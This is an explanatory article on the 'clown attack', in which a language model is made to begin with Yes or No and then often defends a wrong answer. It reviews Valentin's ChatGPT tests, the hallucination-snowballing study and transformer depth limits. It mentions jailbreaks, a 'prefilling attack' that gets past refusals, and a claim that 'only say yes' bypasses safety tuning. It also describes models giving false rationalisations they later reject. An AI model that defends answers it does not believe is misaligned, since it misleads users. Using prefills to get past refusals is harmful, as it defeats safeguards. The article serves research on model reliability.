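# The "clown attack": how asking a language model to begin with Yes or No can turn a right answer wrong

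## What is the "clown attack"?

The "clown attack" is an informal name for a way of getting a wrong answer out of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The user asks a yes-or-no question and tells the model to begin its reply with "Yes" or "No". The model must then answer before it has written any reasoning, and the explanation that follows often defends the answer even when it is wrong. *ChatGPT has trouble giving an answer before explaining its reasoning*, a post by Valentin, gives an early demonstration using the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. When Valentin required a "Yes" or "No" before the argument, ChatGPT answered "Yes" and argued for it. After a small change to the prompt, which Valentin called "cosmetic", ChatGPT answered "No" and argued for that, somewhat less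 confidently.

The post is undated. It describes ChatGPT as built on GPT-3 and does not mention GPT-4, so Valentin probably wrote it between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Unlike many later models, ChatGPT at that time wrote no hidden reasoning before its visible reply, so the first word the user saw was also the first thing the model produced.

Valentin did not use the name "clown attack", and its origin in this sense is undocumented. It may refer to how foolish a capable model can look when it argues for a plain mistake, but this is a guess. The word "attack" fits Valentin's purpose of finding a new "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a chatbot past the rules its developers trained into it. It doesn't fit most other users, who usually just want a short answer when they ask for a yes or no first. On LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion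 of AI risk, the 2023 post *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* uses the term for a way of discrediting an idea among humans by arranging for low-status people to voice it, so that everyone else shies away from it. In one of the post's examples, right-wing "clowns" are the main people seen talking about Edward Snowden's revelations. Researchers who study the Yes-or-No effect instead use the terms "hallucination snowballing", "answer-first prompting" or "post-hoc rationalisation", and most of the evidence appears under those terms.

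### How a chatbot writes a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. "Yes" and "No" are usually one token each. Every token has a number in a fixed list, and the network converts that number into a vector, a long row of values. Tokens with related meanings, such as "say" and "speak", tend to have similar vectors.

To write a reply, the model takes all the text so far, including the user's prompt, and runs it through the network once. This run, called a forward pass, yields a probability for every token in the list as the possible next one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. If $c$ is the prompt and $x_1,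 \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid c) = P(x_1 \mid c) \times P(x_2 \mid c, x_1) \times \dots \times P(x_n \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}).$$

When $x_1$ must be "Yes" or "No", the verdict comes from the factor $P(x_1 \mid c)$, which depends only on the prompt. The explanation can't affect the verdict because it hasn't been written yet, but every later factor is conditioned on the verdict.

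What a model writes thus becomes input for its next step. Luke Plant argues in *ChatGPT: it has no inner monologue or meta-cognition* that ChatGPT cannot do a calculation with several parts "in its head" but is much more likely to get it right when it works "out loud". Plant gave it a problem with an invented function called Glibolia. ChatGPT got the result wrong without showing its working and right when it showed it. When Plant asked about the discrepancy, ChatGPT replied that it had earlier given the seventh even number in the sequence by mistake. It could not have read this explanation off its earlier reply, which contained no working.

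The software does not always pick the most probable token. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable one. At temperature $T$, each token's chance is proportional to its original probability raised to the power $1/T$. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 80% and "Yes" 20%. At temperature 1, one reply in five begins with "Yes". At 0.5, about one in seventeen does, and close to zero, almost none do. Valentin speculated that this explains some of ChatGPT's sillier replies, since one unlucky draw near the start can spoil everything that builds on it. The idea fits mistakes that come and go when a user repeats the same question, but not mistakes where the model gives the wrong word the higher probability. A lower temperature makes those more regular.

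"Begin with Yes or No" only works once a model has been trained to follow instructions. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. After this stage, the model only continues documents. Given a question, it may add more questions, as on a quiz sheet. Developers then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, which is called instruction tuning. After that, a request to begin with "Yes" or "No" shifts most of the probability at the first position of the response onto those two words.

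In *Prompting: "only say yes"*, stevenic, a user of OpenAI's developer forum, showed how far this obedience can go. After the prompt "only say yes", the model returned only "Yes.", which is two tokens including the full stop. A similar prompt without the words "only say" had no such effect. Stevenic attributed the difference to instruction tuning but warned that this was largely personal theory. The post also says the prompt bypasses all of OpenAI's safety tuning, which is an overstatement because a model that replies only "Yes." to a dangerous request gives the user no useful information.

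### Valentin's other tests

Valentin came to the Yes-or-No trick by way of a longer exercise. In a single conversation with ChatGPT, Valentin defined four "bots", each a small instruction for turning an input into an output:

- ContainerBot names the container of a thing.
- CapitalBot returns any word with the same first letter as the input.
- SynonymBot returns a synonym.
- PoemBot writes a poem based on the word it receives.

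Valentin chained the bots into a pipeline, supplied a word and had ChatGPT carry out the steps. Valentin then repeated the exercise with the word "shoe", but asked ChatGPT to give the final result before the steps. ChatGPT wrote a poem about a shoe and then listed the steps, which evidently went from "shoe" to "box" to "package" to "parcel", so the poem should have been about a parcel. (ChatGPT had also treated "box" and "package" as starting with the same letter, a mistake Valentin chose to ignore.) Now that "parcel" was in the conversation, Valentin could point out the mismatch and get a poem about a parcel.

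The post slightly overstates the problem when it explains the failure by saying that "shoe" was the only information ChatGPT had about the poem. The conversation also contained the definitions of all four bots, so the prompt was enough to determine the answer, and only the intermediate words were missing. A model can work through only a limited number of intermediate steps before its first token, because a forward pass has a fixed size.

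ChatGPT had already committed to a shoe, but it still worked its way to "parcel" and did not adjust the steps to fit the poem. The pipeline is therefore an example of a premature answer going wrong, but not of a model defending that answer afterwards. Valentin does not dwell on this, though it bears directly on the clown attack.

In the trolley problem example, by contrast, the argument did follow the opening word, but neither "Yes" nor "No" was a mistake, because philosophers disagree about the problem. Valentin also had to change the prompt to get the "No", and that change may have influenced the argument directly as well as through the first word.

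Valentin had expected the opening word to "decide the fate of the rest of the argumentation", but two further attempts went against this. In one, ChatGPT used the ambiguity of ordinary language to stay correct whichever word it began with, though its argument relied partly on a point about density that Valentin was not sure of. It did much the same with a political question. Valentin concluded that "Yes" or "No" may be too few tokens to strongly influence the reply, which then becomes an exercise in style. For instance, "Yes, 1900 is divisible by four, but it was not a leap year" and "No, 1900 was not a leap year" begin with opposite words but give the same answer.

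There were only four demonstrations, all on one early chatbot, with no counts of how often each result occurred, so they don't show how common these behaviours are. They do suggest treating the wrong first word and the defence of it as separate events, because ChatGPT produced each without the other.

### Flips, and four requests that look alike

A flip is a case in which a model answers a question correctly when it reasons first and wrongly when it answers first. Suppose a model is asked whether 1900 was a leap year. The rule most people remember, one year in four, gives "Yes". The full rule excludes century years unless they are divisible by 400, so the correct answer is "No". The model's answer would be a flip if it reached "No" after writing out the full rule but, when told to begin with "Yes" or "No", wrote "Yes" and explained that 1900 is divisible by four.

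A single pair of replies like this does not prove much. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses at random in both orders will be right when it reasons first and wrong when it answers first on about a quarter of them, and the reverse on another quarter. Measuring the effect requires asking many questions, preferably several times each, and counting the changes in both directions.

"Begin with Yes or No" is a narrow form of a very common request, which is to answer first and explain afterwards. No Longer Set's *A Simple Trick to Help ChatGPT Provide Correct Answers* quotes a newsletter that compares the prompt "State the answer and then explain your reasoning", a wording many university exams use, with one that asks for the reasoning first. The newsletter recommends the second because, it says, a model that has to start with the answer will guess and then try to justify the guess.

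People easily confuse the clown attack with several other requests that make a reply open with a bare verdict. The requests differ in who decides the verdict and whether anything follows it.

| Request | Example | Who settles the verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with Yes or No | "Was 1900 a leap year? Begin with Yes or No." | The model | An explanation |
| Begin with Yes | "Was 1900 a leap year? Begin with Yes." | The user | An explanation |
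| Prefill | The caller writes "Yes," at the start of the model's own reply | The caller | Whatever the model adds |
| One word only | "Was 1900 a leap year? Answer with a single word." | The model | Nothing |

An instruction to begin with Yes or No makes the model answer before it explains, but lets it choose which answer to give. The model can therefore choose a wrong answer and then give a wrong explanation for it. Such an explanation is a rationalisation, meaning that it fits an answer already given but did not produce that answer. Sometimes the model supports its answer with a false claim that it rejects when asked about it separately. Researchers call such a claim a snowballed hallucination.

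With "Begin with Yes", the user chooses the opening word, so it doesn't show what the model would have answered, and if it is wrong, the mistake is the user's. The explanation can still be wrong, and it shows whether the model argues for the "Yes" or finds a way round it, as ChatGPT did on the political question. "Only say yes" leaves no explanation to examine. The reply shouldn't count as an error, because the model is only saying what the user told it to say.

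A prefill is text that the caller places at the start of the model's reply, where the provider allows it, and the model continues from there. The model can't disobey a prefilled "Yes" as it can the instruction "Begin with Yes", and no instruction in the prompt shows that the word was the user's idea. Prefills are therefore good for studying commitment, the effect of an answer already written on the text that follows. Because the caller supplies the answer, only the continuation can count as the model's mistake.

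A prefill can also stop just before the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions* (2025) uses one in multiple-choice tests where the examiner compares the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options as its first token. The examiner learns little from this comparison if the model puts much of its probability on some other opening, as it may do. The prefill steers the first generated token towards a valid option, which substantially improves on the standard method. The model still chooses the option itself, so it can still answer wrongly. The paper takes the term "prefilling attack" from security research, where an attacker starts the model's reply with words of agreement to get past a refusal.

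When a prompt asks for a one-word answer, the model still chooses the answer but can't explain it, so a wrong answer comes without any rationalisation, correction or qualification. *Why does ChatGPT think mammoths were alive December* discusses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, who noticed that chatbots often answer "yes" to "answer with a single word: were any mammoths still alive in December". Alexander thought that they miss the natural assumption that the question is about last December, and instead answer whether a mammoth was alive in any December, and the answer to that is yes. A sentence of explanation would probably have exposed the misunderstanding, but the single word looks the same as a plain error about mammoths.

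## What happens when a chatbot answers first and explains afterwards?

Valentin's demonstrations did not include counts. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 model then behind ChatGPT, 1,500 yes-or-no questions each. They counted the wrong answers and how often the models could recognise the false claims they had made to support those answers. Researchers call a false statement by a language model a hallucination and often blame it on a gap in the model's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some hallucinations come instead from an earlier mistake in the same reply. They ran the tests in April and May 2023 on models that wrote no hidden reasoning before replying, so the results describe chatbots of that period.

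### The questions

Zhang and colleagues used three sets of 500 questions. In the first, the question was whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. They picked only primes, so the right answer was always "Yes". In the second, the question was whether any US senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given college. They paired the states with twelve colleges and removed by hand every pair that fitted a real senator, so the right answer was always "No". In the third, the prompt listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities, and the question was whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The flights always formed two separate networks of seven cities, with the starting point in one and the destination in the other, so the right answer was also always "No".

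Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave all the questions in each set the same right answer, so that wrong answers would lead to claims that are easy to check. A model that wrongly calls a number composite (not prime) will usually offer factors, and a model that wrongly finds a route will list its flights. The researchers also expected many errors on the prime and flight questions, because they argue from complexity theory that one forward pass is too little computation to answer them.

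The prompts did not tell the models how to begin. The software used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. Many of the other replies gave the verdict within a few words, with openings such as "There is no record of a U.S. Senator".

### How the models checked their own claims

When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime, it answered no and gave the explanation that 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. They then asked in a new session, where GPT-4 had no access to its earlier reply, whether 13 is a factor of 9677. GPT-4 correctly answered no, which makes the earlier factorisation a snowballed hallucination.

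They did the same for every wrong answer. For the primes, they had ChatGPT extract the proposed factors from the reply and asked the original model about each factor. For the senators, they asked whether the named person had represented the state and whether the person had attended the college. For the flights, they listed the legs of the proposed route by hand and asked whether each was valid and whether consecutive legs connected. If the model accepted its false claim in the new session, they did not count it as snowballed, since the model may simply have had the fact wrong.

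Some replies combine true statements with one false statement that the answer depends on. Asked whether a New Hampshire senator had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered "Yes" and named John P. Hale, who did represent the state. The reply correctly gave his college as Bowdoin but falsely added that he later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. In the new session, GPT-4 said that his alma mater was Bowdoin, not Pennsylvania, though the check did not ask about the law school. For one flight question, GPT-4 proposed a route with five legs. Four were on the list, but the one that joined the two separate networks was not.

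### The results

The paper's appendix breaks down the errors by set. The "rejected" columns give the share of wrong answers whose supporting claim the model itself rejected in the new session.

| Questions | ChatGPT wrong | ChatGPT rejected | GPT-4 wrong | GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 339 of 500 (67.8%) | 125 of 339 (36.9%) | 374 of 500 (74.8%) | 346 of 374 (92.5%) |
| Senators | 153 of 500 (30.6%) | 98 of 153 (64.1%) | 435 of 500 (87.0%) | 323 of 435 (74.3%) |
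| Flights | 410 of 500 (82.0%) | 396 of 410 (96.6%) | 442 of 500 (88.4%) | 417 of 442 (94.3%) |
| Published mean | 60.13% | 67.37% | 83.40% | 87.03% |

Average accuracy was thus 39.87% for ChatGPT and only 16.6% for GPT-4, which was supposed to be the better model. (The paper gives 68.6% for ChatGPT's rejected claims about senators, but 98 of 153 is 64.1%. If the count is right, ChatGPT's mean for rejected claims should be just under 66%.) ChatGPT rejected nearly all of its invented flights but little more than a third of its false factorisations, so for most of its errors on primes there is no evidence that it knew enough to answer correctly.

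Valentin's idea of an unlucky draw near the start can't explain these errors, because greedy decoding involves no random draws. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, the results changed little. GPT-4's mean error rate fell from 83.40% to 82.53% at 0.6 and 81.67% at 0.9, and ChatGPT's fell from 60.13% to 58.53% at both settings. The share of false claims that the models rejected hardly changed either.

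Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each of the 1,500 questions, GPT-4 went from 1,251 errors to 58 (37 on primes, 21 on flights and none on senators). ChatGPT went from 902 to 141, including 139 on flights. Zhang and colleagues do not report how individual questions changed, but the totals imply at least 1,193 flips from wrong to right for GPT-4 and 761 for ChatGPT, if the step-by-step replies count as giving reasoning before the answer.

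Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report a snowballing rate of 94.90% for GPT-4 under this prompt, but that is a share of the few errors that remained. GPT-4 rejected its own false claim for 20 of its 21 wrong answers about flights and 35 of its 37 about primes, and 94.90% is the mean of those two percentages. Its snowballed hallucinations fell from 72.4% to 3.7% of all questions. They describe ChatGPT's rate as similarly high, but their appendix gives a mean of 44.25%, because ChatGPT's two wrong answers about primes, neither of them snowballed, count as much in the mean as its 139 about flights.

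Errors can snowball even without a wrong opening word. In one step-by-step reply, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, and then used the invented third flight in its route. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models trained to reason before replying. Their final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the first reasoning step was wrong. Harder questions may explain part of that gap, since they could cause both wrong first steps and wrong final answers, but accuracy was also 33% lower after a wrong first step among the easier questions.

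### A lean towards one answer

The design's weakest point is that every question in a set has the same right answer. A model that always answered "No" would score 0% on the primes and 100% on the senators without working anything out. GPT-4's average of 16.6% should raise suspicion, because a model that could not work out the answers and guessed "Yes" and "No" equally often would get about half of them right.

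GPT-4 mostly said "No" about the primes and "Yes" about the senators and flights, which does not fit a general preference for either answer. Any lean must depend on the kind of question. For the primes, a lean toward "No" could plausibly come from their rarity. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so "not prime" is a good guess for a number that someone mentions at random.

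A public dispute in July 2023 showed how much a lean towards one answer can matter. Three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had given the 500 primes to the March and June versions of the same two models, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's had risen from 7.4% to 86.8%. (The article describes these as repeated answers about one number, 17077, but they covered 500 different primes.) *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, also tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March GPT-4 called almost all of those prime too, while the June version called almost everything composite. GPT-3.5 had moved the other way, so the change was mostly in which answer each model favoured.

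*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) later balanced the test by adding 500 composites from the same range to the 500 primes. When the prompt asked only for a "Yes" or "No", accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The March and June versions of GPT-4 scored 59.6% and 51.0%, and those of GPT-3.5 scored 50.5% and 60.4%. The models therefore judged primes poorly without written reasoning, though the all-prime set had wrongly suggested that they did far worse than chance.

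The same doubt applies to the step-by-step result. On the balanced set, asking for reasoning raised the March GPT-4 from 59.6% to 84.0%. But about two-thirds of the composites in this range end in an even digit or a 5, so someone who called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84% without doing any division. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 did the same, but other evidence suggests it. The composites in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* all had no factor below 30, so the last digit was no help, and the March GPT-4 called most of them prime. It typically listed the possible divisors and then said that none of them worked, without showing any divisions.

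Zhang and colleagues probably used this March version, since they ran their tests in April and May. Much of the fall in GPT-4's errors on primes, from 374 to 37, may therefore have come from its default answer changing from "composite" to "prime". Chen and colleagues balanced only the primes, so their results do not show whether a change of default also affected the answers on senators or flights. A real improvement is easier to believe for the flights, because the prompt contains a short list that the model can search in writing.

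*SCE* (2025), which proposes a way to make the output of language models more reliable, reuses the prime and senator sets, in each of which every question has the same right answer. A method can score well on such a set just by favouring that answer, even if it can't recognise what is true.

### Did the first word cause the false claim?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models make these false claims to stay consistent with their earlier mistakes. The check in a new session shows that the model could judge the claim correctly under other conditions, but not that the opening word caused the error.

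One reason is that the check has the same flaw as the original questions. A prime has no proper factors and an invented flight is never on the list, so the right reply about a false factor or flight is always "No". The check on primes also ended with "Answer with either Yes or No", so the model had to judge each factor without written reasoning. A model that tended to say "No" to any question about a large number would call primes composite in the first stage and reject its own factors in the second, so consistency need not play a part. Including some true factors and real flights would have exposed this tendency, but the paper reports no such control.

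However, the models also accepted some false claims, so a blanket "No" does not fully explain their answers. ChatGPT accepted most of its own false factors. GPT-4 accepted that Willis Smith, a real senator from North Carolina, had gone to Dartmouth, and supplied a graduation year, although he never went there.

Another difference is that the model had to find factors in the first stage but only check a given one in the second, and finding a factor is harder than checking one. It might have proposed 13 as a factor of 9677 even without writing "No" first, for instance if someone had asked it to factorise the number.

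The explanation also does not always agree with the opening word. When Chen and colleagues asked the March version of GPT-3.5 whether 17077 is prime, it wrote "No", worked through the steps, and concluded that it is. Zhang and colleagues classified replies by their opening word, so they would have counted this one as wrong.

Cleaner tests keep the question fixed and change only the surrounding text. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) compares a model's answers with and without a prompt meant to induce snowballing, and identifies questions the model gets wrong only with that prompt. For models that take both images and text, *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that performance dropped by at least 31% when the conversation already contained a false claim about the picture. Both results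 suggest that earlier errors in the text can cause later ones, though neither concerns a model's own opening "Yes" or "No".

Consistency also can't explain why the model's first answer was wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists snowballing as one of many causes of hallucination and puts more weight on incentives. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who train models to score well also train them to guess. This would help explain why GPT-4 answered at once instead of writing that it needed to work the problem out. The two explanations are compatible, because the model guesses first and then makes the false claim that supports its guess.

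The study did not test the clown attack directly, because its prompts did not tell the models to begin with "Yes" or "No". The models did so anyway in nearly every reply, so the instruction could have changed the first token in at most 4.33% of GPT-4's replies and 1.60% of ChatGPT's. The results show what often followed when these models answered first, but not how the instruction would affect a model that would otherwise have reasoned first. Comparison with the step-by-step prompt doesn't isolate the effect of order either, because that prompt also makes replies longer and asks for more care.

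### Repeating the test on later models

The conference version of the paper, by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), has the same title and adds results for an open model, Llama 2 70B chat, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 retested in March 2024. Wrong answers were still common, as these error rates show.

| Model | Primes | Senators | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat | 49.6% | 53.0% | 97.4% |
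| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 94.6% | 74.2% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 98.8% | 52.6% | 76.2% |

All three rejected more than 90% of their own false claims on average. Zhang and colleagues write that the repeat supports their conclusions, and it does support their finding of high error rates. But GPT-4's changes since 2023 again look like a shift in which answer it favors. It got more of the prime number questions wrong and fewer of the senator and flight questions wrong, and both changes mean that it said "No" more often.

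They also tried beam search on Llama 2, which keeps several candidate replies in progress (ten in this case) and chooses among them by the probability of the whole text. A reply that begins with the right word could in principle be chosen over one that begins with the wrong word and continues with false support for it. Errors on primes fell from 49.6% to 35.2%, but errors on senators rose from 53.0% to 73.0%, and the mean stayed at 66.67%. More "Yes" answers in both sets would produce this pattern. Step-by-step prompting did not help Llama 2 overall either, and its errors on primes rose to 73.4%.

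The problem returned for the OpenAI models when the questions were harder. Zhang and colleagues combined three questions into one, for example by asking whether any of 2171, 2843 and 1289 is not prime. (The right answer was supposed to be "No" every time, but 2171 is 13 × 167, so at least this sample question is faulty.) Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 got 56.87% of these questions wrong on average and GPT-3.5 got 60.20% wrong. Having three chances to make a mistake explains only a small part of the increase. If GPT-4 had misjudged each number independently at its earlier rate of 7.4%, it would have failed about 21% of the questions about primes, but it failed 70.4%. When Zhang and colleagues read the replies, they found that the models were again committing to an answer too early, even though the prompt asked them to think step by step.

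The original set-up is harder to reproduce on newer models because many of them no longer answer first unless told to. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) compared models from December 2023 and August 2024 on true-or-false reasoning problems. Without special instructions, the older models usually wrote just "True" or "False", while the newer ones wrote out their reasoning.

Some recent scores on the old questions are weak evidence about snowballing. The security scanner garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses, includes all three question sets but checks only how the reply begins. On the flight questions, a model fails if its reply starts with "Yes". AVID (2026), a public database of AI failures, reports that Google's small Gemma 3n E4B passed 90 times out of 100 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 passed all 100. A pass can mean that the model solved the problem,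 but a model also passes if it reasons its way to a false route or always says "No". Garak also doesn't use a second session to test whether a model rejects its own claims.

Zhang and colleagues had also predicted that snowballing would appear in ordinary long answers, where one mistake would trigger more. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested this by checking the individual claims in long factual replies. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The ratio grew mainly because the error rate after a true claim fell from 74% to 29% in the larger models. The figures imply that the error rate after a false claim also fell, from about 80% to about 50%, so the larger models were more accurate in both situations.

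False claims might also cluster because some topics are harder. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by looking only at replies that contained both true and false claims. Chakrabarti then adjusted the next-token probabilities at points where the model and a stronger model diverged sharply, to reduce the spread of their disagreement. False claims in the rest of the reply fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This is better evidence of causation than a check in a new session, but the method needs the stronger model's probabilities, and the experiment did not involve yes-or-no questions.

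## Why can the first word be wrong when the model could work out the answer?

Since consistency can't explain a wrong first word, the cause must lie in the forward pass that produces it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. Each layer holds one vector for every token in the text so far. It updates all the vectors at once, using information from earlier positions to update each one, and passes the results to the next layer. A single layer can therefore do many computations in parallel, but a step that needs the result of another step has to wait for a later layer. Developers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so a hard question goes through exactly as many as an easy one.

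Writing out the reasoning gets around this limit, because the model feeds each new token into its bottom layer on the next forward pass. A result that emerged only near the top layer in one pass can then be used by the early layers in the next. A model that writes 200 tokens of reasoning goes through its layers 200 times before it answers Yes or No.

### Is 391 prime?

The answer is no, because 391 = 17 × 23. Anyone checking on paper only needs to try the primes up to 19, since the square root of 391 is just under 20 and every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. A model that reasons first might write that 391 is odd, its digits add up to 13 and it ends in 1, which rules out 2, 3 and 5. It might then write that dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 6, dividing by 11 leaves 6 and dividing by 13 leaves 1, before trying 17 and finding that 17 × 23 = 391. Each step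 is a small calculation, and after the last one the model only has to answer "No" based on the factorisation it has just written.

A model told to begin with "Yes" or "No" has to do all of this, or something that can stand in for it, before the first word. If $q$ is the question, $r$ the written reasoning and $y$ the verdict, the two orders are

$$\text{answer-first:}\quad y \sim p(y \mid q)$$

$$\text{reasoning-first:}\quad r \sim p(r \mid q), \quad \text{then} \quad y \sim p(y \mid q, r)$$

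where "$\sim$" means "is drawn from". Averaged over all the reasoning the model might write, the chance of a verdict $y$ in the reasoning-first order is

$$\sum_r p(r \mid q)\, p(y \mid q, r).$$

If a model's probabilities were perfectly consistent with one another, this sum would equal $p(y \mid q)$ and the order would make no difference. But the model does not work out the sum before it answers. Its $p(y \mid q)$ is a separate estimate that the network makes in one pass, and nothing guarantees that the two match. (The prompts also differ slightly, because one of them contains the instruction about how to begin.)

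An example with invented numbers shows how much reasoning first can change the answer. Suppose the model's first pass gives "Yes" 60% and "No" 40%, because 391 looks like a prime. Under greedy decoding, it would say "Yes" every time it answered first. Now suppose the model finds the factor 17 in 90% of its written attempts and then says "No" 99% of the time. In the other 10%, it misses the factor and says "No" only 20% of the time. Its chance of saying "No" after reasoning is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 91%.

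Experiments on real models suggest that a model often works out the answer to a hard problem only as it writes. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning partway and forced it to answer at once. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the open model Qwen3-32B was right 13.3% of the time with a quarter of its reasoning, 33.3% with half and 60.0% with three-quarters. The reasoning it had kept already stated the answer for 15.8%, 38.3% and 68.3% of the problems, so the model gave few right answers that it had not already written down. Shuffling the sentences of the full reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points across the models and tests, so one pass is enough to find an answer that is already somewhere in the text.

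### What one pass can compute

Theorists study the limit by comparing a forward pass to a circuit made of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any of them is, and a majority gate if more than half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays the same however long the input is. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These circuits can count, add and multiply, but they can't take more steps in sequence when a longer input requires them.

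An earlier result showed that a transformer that answers at once can only solve problems in TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much more it can solve by writing tokens before the answer. In this table, $n$ is the length of the input.

| Tokens written first | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
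| About log *n* | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows like log *n* |
| About *n* | Among others, every pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise while reading the input once |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proofs of the gains, the transformer writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and looks up earlier tokens to find what the machine has stored. With about $n^2$ tokens, it can decide whether a route exists through a network of one-way connections, the same problem as the flight questions in the snowballing study. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem where only log $n$ tokens would help, so a few words of preamble may add little.

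The first row is still correct. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, so they don't settle any question of a fixed size. A large enough network could simply store the answer to every possible question with twelve flights and fourteen cities. The claim that finding a route is too hard for one pass also depends on TC⁰ being smaller than certain other classes, which most complexity theorists believe but Merrill and Sabharwal had to assume. The limits apply to every transformer, however it was trained, but the proofs of the gains show only that some suitable transformer exists, in a slightly modified design, so a chatbot that is allowed to write 10,000 tokens may still write bad ones.

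He and colleagues tested how the limit depends on the number of layers. In one version of their task, the model reads a list of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations and has to name the final orientation. Small transformers were trained on an abstract form of this problem. When they wrote down the running result after each step, they were right for every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with meaningless text, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing. Transformers trained to answer without writing could follow about 8 steps with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

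Large language models have far more layers than that (Qwen3-235B has 94), so lack of depth can't explain everything that goes wrong on short problems. He and colleagues gave the rotation task in words to general-purpose Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, none scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. The models did no better on an easier variant that one pass can in principle solve at any length. The researchers' theory does not predict failure at four rotations, although they present the fall to guessing level as confirmation of it. It seems more likely that these models had never learned to do the task in one pass, whether or not one pass would be enough.

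### Is primality too hard for one pass?

Zhang and colleagues expected errors on their prime questions for the same theoretical reason as on the flights, but no known theorem supports this for primes. Allender, Saks and Shparlinski (1999) proved in *A Lower Bound for Primality* that testing for primes is at least as hard as any problem in TC⁰, because shallow circuits could solve every TC⁰ problem if they had gates that recognised primes. It follows that shallow circuits can't test for primes if their only gates are AND, OR, NOT and gates that check divisibility by one fixed prime. But TC⁰ circuits have majority gates, which are more powerful, and the proof leaves open whether these circuits can test for primes. *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages* (2019) still described the 1999 result as the best lower bound for primes from circuit complexity.

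More is known about what a transformer can do by writing out steps. *Progress in number theory in the years 1998-2009* (2010) describes the test that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published in 2004, the first to settle whether any number is prime in polynomial time. Together with the last row of the table, this means that some transformer could test a number of any length if it wrote enough steps. It could not do so by trial division, which may need about 10⁴⁸ divisions for a 100-digit number.

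Trial division doesn't need many steps in sequence for a number as small as 391. None of the eight divisions depends on the result of another, so a wide, shallow network could do them all at the same time. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a hand-built network that does this with only two blocks, each made of an attention step and a processing step. The first attention step combines the digits into a single value. The network then has 65 units, one for each prime up to 316, and each unit fires only if its prime divides the number. For 391, the units for 17 and 23 would both fire, and a further step would suppress all but the smallest. The design should be exactly right for every number from 2 to 99,999, which includes all the primes Zhang and colleagues used.

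An ordinary language model couldn't copy this design directly, because its units use a specially chosen function and very precise arithmetic, but the design shows that two blocks are enough in principle. A chatbot probably lacks the 65 detectors, since training on ordinary text does little to produce them. That training gives it far more practice at short divisions written out one at a time, as in schoolbooks. Writing out the divisions therefore helps with 391 by breaking an unfamiliar calculation into familiar ones, even if the model has enough blocks to answer directly.

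He and colleagues found a case where training failed to produce a solution that was possible. One of their tasks also had 60 possible answers, and a transformer could in theory always find the right one in a single pass. But transformers trained without written steps were right only a quarter of the time on the longest inputs. They had learned to work out the part of the answer that depends only on counting, which left four possibilities, and they guessed among those.

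### How much can models do without writing?

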